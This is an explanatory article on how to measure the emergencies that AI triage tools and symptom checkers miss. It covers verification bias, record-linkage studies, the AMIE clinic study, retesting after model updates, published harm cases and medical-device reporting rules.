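Verification bias arises when reviewers establish the true answer mainly for the cases a system flagged. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 conversations, 20 of which involve an emergency. It flags 100 conversations, including 15 of the emergencies, and misses the other five. If reviewers check only the flagged conversations, its maker will calculate a sensitivity of 100% (15 of 15) instead of the true 75% (15 of 20).

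| Conversations checked | Emergencies found | Measured sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 100 flagged | 15 | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| The 100 flagged, plus one that a family complained about | 16 | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 15 of 20 (75%) |

Checking flagged cases is still a good way to measure false alarms. Healthdirect Australia's *Audit of the healthdirect nurse triage service* examined calls in which nurses advised going to an emergency department, because the share of such calls had risen to nearly a quarter. Such an audit can show whether nurses send too many people to hospital, but it can't find the callers they should have sent but didn't.

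Reviewers can avoid the bias by assessing everyone. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish study in which nurses assessed all 877 patients who had used the Omaolo symptom checker, whatever it had advised. Omaolo had under-triaged 151 of them (17.2%). In 21 cases the nurse considered the patient urgent and Omaolo did not, though the researchers reviewed those cases and found no harm to safety. This was feasible because the patients had come to a health centre, whereas people using a chatbot at home have no nurse on hand to assess them.

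### Five ways to look for misses

| Method | Main cost | What it can find | What it overlooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random review of unflagged conversations | Clinicians' reading time | Warning signs that the patient typed and the system ignored | Facts that the system never asked about |
| Follow-up calls | Staff time, with repeated attempts | Later diagnoses, and whether the patient followed the advice | Patients who don't answer |
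| Linkage to hospital and death records | Identifying details, legal agreements and a long wait | Emergency visits, admissions and deaths | Illness that no linked service recorded |
| Incident reports | Very little | Failures that nobody had thought to test for | Any miss that nobody connects with the system |
| Retesting after every change | Computing, and clinicians to judge changed answers | Emergencies that the old version caught and the new one misses | Kinds of emergency that the test doesn't include |

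Random review takes a lot of reading because misses are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, the assistant missed 500 emergencies among the 891,500 that were unflagged. A clinician who read 3,000 of these at random, at three minutes each, would spend 150 hours and find one or two misses on average. The clinician would have almost a one in five chance of finding none.

Reviewers can improve those odds by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. They might read half of the unflagged conversations that mention the chest or breathing and 1% of the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, they would count each miss in the first group as two and each miss in the second as 100.

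Reviewers see only the transcript, however many conversations they read. If a man having a heart attack writes "heartburn" and the assistant never asks what he was doing when it began, the advice to take an antacid looks reasonable. A follow-up call a week later could reveal the heart attack. But only about 39% of patients answered Penda Health's follow-up call, and patients in intensive care are unlikely to answer.

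### Linking advice to later hospital visits and deaths

Record linkage matches the advice a person received to their later hospital and death records. Some of the largest examples come from England's NHS 111 telephone service, which is not an AI system, but the method would be the same for one. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) linked the calls of 40,261 adults with suspected COVID-19 to records from general practices, hospitals and the death register. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them had died or needed organ support. The service had advised 310 of the 1,200 to look after themselves or seek non-urgent care, which gives a sensitivity of 74.2%. A review of only the 15,925 callers given urgent advice would have missed all 310.

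Some of the 310 had probably received sensible advice and become much sicker afterwards. To allow for this, the researchers also assessed repeat callers using their last call before they deteriorated, which raised sensitivity only to 77.3%. This adjustment doesn't account for people who got worse and didn't call again.

A companion study of ambulance calls, *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, found fewer misses and many more false alarms. Of 2,000 callers who did not get an emergency response, 70 died or needed organ support, which is 5% of everyone with that outcome. The service sent ambulances to 4,230 people who neither went to hospital nor deteriorated.

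Alamoudi and colleagues found one comparable study of a deployed symptom checker, a US tool that patients used through their online health records during the pandemic. Sixteen patients visited an emergency department within 48 hours of using it, and the tool had recommended emergency care to 14 of them (87.5%). With so few visits, the true figure could be from 62% to 98%. Of all the patients the tool advised to seek emergency care, 53% had no recorded visit in that time.

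An emergency visit is also a poor stand-in for an emergency. If the tool wrongly reassures a patient and he believes it, he makes no visit, so this measure counts the advice as correct. It also counts correct advice as wrong when worried people go to hospital despite being told they don't need to. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls to emergency department records and found that 11% of callers advised to use self-care or primary care went to an emergency department anyway. Counting all 289,748 of them as misses would greatly exaggerate the number of missed emergencies. Deaths, organ support and admissions are better evidence of a serious miss.

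Researchers must also decide how long to track patients after they receive advice. An Australian linkage study, *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, looked for hospital visits within 24 hours of low-urgency advice. A window that short would miss a man who collapses on the third day. A 30-day window would include his hospital visit, but in a general service it would also count unrelated visits, such as one for a hip broken in the meantime.

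*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) combined linkage with a survey to study adults who used the Ada symptom checker through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. The researchers searched CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed participants who had none. Of 717 people, 152 made an emergency visit, compared with 96 who had planned one before using Ada, so the tool did not keep people away from hospital overall.

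People who had planned an emergency visit but chose less urgent care after using Ada are the more worrying group. Physicians could judge the outcome for 29 of them and considered 27 right to have avoided the emergency department. The share who were wrong to avoid it could be as high as 22%, the upper limit of the confidence interval.

These results leave out most of the people Ada might have wrongly reassured. The researchers didn't learn what 749 of the 1,470 participants did, and they had no clinical notes to judge the care of 50 who stayed at home. They had also told participants not to use Ada in an emergency, and about 4% of the people they invited took part.

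People who leave before receiving any advice are missing from most studies too. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) reports that callers hang up before speaking to anyone in nearly 18% of the 20.6 million calls made to NHS 111 each year. The researchers used linked records to study how long these callers took to reach an emergency department. A chatbot company could study the same question for users who close the chat halfway through, if it could identify them.

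Evidence of this kind is scarce for AI systems. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of AI triage with real primary care patients, published between 2015 and November 2025. They found four, all of rule-based tools. The studies reported no serious adverse events, but no one had systematically looked for any.

### The AMIE clinic study

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tried the most thorough form of monitoring, a physician watching every conversation. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had patients chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The physician followed on a shared screen and had to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

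- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by talking to the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

No physician stopped a chat. According to the preprint, 114 patients began the study, 100 completed the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who also attended their appointment. *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports the same 98 of 114 from the published version.

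There were no stops, but the preprint describes three remarks that physicians made to patients, two of them about emergencies. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In the other, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Live Well News reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

The study provides very little evidence about missed emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to do so safely with real patients "remains unstudied". The screening missed two patients who turned out during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental health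 concern that didn't match the reason recorded for their visit. It could also miss a patient with an emergency, but researchers can't rely on that to test the system.

No stops occurred in 100 chats, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The researchers replaced the model behind AMIE after 50 chats because it had become too slow, so the upper bound for each version is closer to 6%. These bounds apply to stops among patients already judged safe to wait, so even 10,000 such chats without a stop would not show how many heart attacks AMIE would miss.

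### Retesting after a change

Brodeur and colleagues expected the replacement model to perform only slightly worse. A maker that changes a model in live use needs to check this, because a new version can be better on average and still miss an emergency that the old one caught. Rerunning a stored set of cases on the new version and comparing its answers with the old ones, case by case, will reveal such misses if the set includes that kind of emergency.

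Noora Health found retesting its original system a burden because every change to the prompt required a full evaluation and coordination between several teams. TRACE lets clinicians change a rule without a full evaluation, which Jagga and colleagues count as an advantage. But at their figure of 0.093 cents per query, the computing for all 427 test queries costs only about 40 cents, excluding translation. If only the rules change, Noora could run the symptom lists it has already extracted through the new rules for almost nothing.

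That check matters because feedback from live use can push a system towards missing more emergencies. Staff see false alarms and ask for fewer, while missed emergencies stay hidden. In one of TRACE's false alarms, a woman reported still bleeding a month after a caesarean. The proposed fix was to narrow the rule for prolonged bleeding. If clinicians narrowed it too far, TRACE would miss dangerous bleeding, and the only visible effect might be fewer complaints.

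### Documented cases of harm

Incident reports and published cases can reveal a miss that no review had found. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who had disturbed vision after a heart procedure and consulted ChatGPT. Its answer reassured him, so he delayed going to hospital, where doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. Like the man with "heartburn", he already had a harmless explanation for his symptoms, and the chatbot supported it.

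*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and was admitted to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors didn't have a record of his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide, which makes his account plausible but doesn't establish what he had asked or read.

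A saved conversation shows what a chatbot wrote, but it is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, found long conversations about suicide in his ChatGPT account and sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. A court has to consider what would have happened without the chatbot. Similarly, the man with disturbed vision might have waited even if he hadn't used a chatbot.

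A well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, which is enough to justify adding it to a test, but it can't show how often the failure occurs. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so a handful of published cases could mean that serious misses are rare or that doctors rarely learn that a patient used the chatbot. Pulse Today reports that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, has warned that GPs increasingly begin consultations by "undoing" incorrect information from AI. His warning suggests that GPs often see patients who have received wrong advice from AI, but it doesn't show how often that advice delays urgent care.

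### What makers must monitor and report

The law requires makers to look for such problems if their product is a medical device. The table summarises the main duties.

| | Monitoring | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Record and investigate complaints | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm | The FDA reviews changes that could significantly affect safety, unless they follow a plan it has already authorised |
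| European Union | Follow a surveillance plan and actively collect data on use | 15 days, ten for a death, two for a serious public health threat | For most diagnostic software, an independent body assesses significant changes |
| Great Britain | Similar to the EU since June 2025 | Same as the EU | Independent assessment for higher-risk software, while makers of the lowest-risk class certify their own |

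In the United States, the maker can set out future updates in a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists what the maker intends to change, how it will test each change and what result counts as a pass. If an update passes, the maker can release it without a new application. This suits software that improves often, but the protection depends on the test. If the test set contains no asthma attacks, an update that makes the software worse at recognising them can still pass. The EU's AI Act is due to add monitoring duties for some medical AI, no earlier than August 2027.

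Reporting deadlines generally run from the day the maker learns of an incident, so if nobody connects a death with the software, the deadline never begins. None of the three regulatory systems specifically requires makers to follow up a random sample of the patients their software reassured, so a company can meet every deadline without knowing how many emergencies its software misses.

General chatbots mostly fall outside these rules because their stated purpose isn't medical. Their makers can replace the underlying model without asking a device regulator, and device law doesn't require them to report that a chatbot missed a heart attack, even if the patient's family sends them the conversation.
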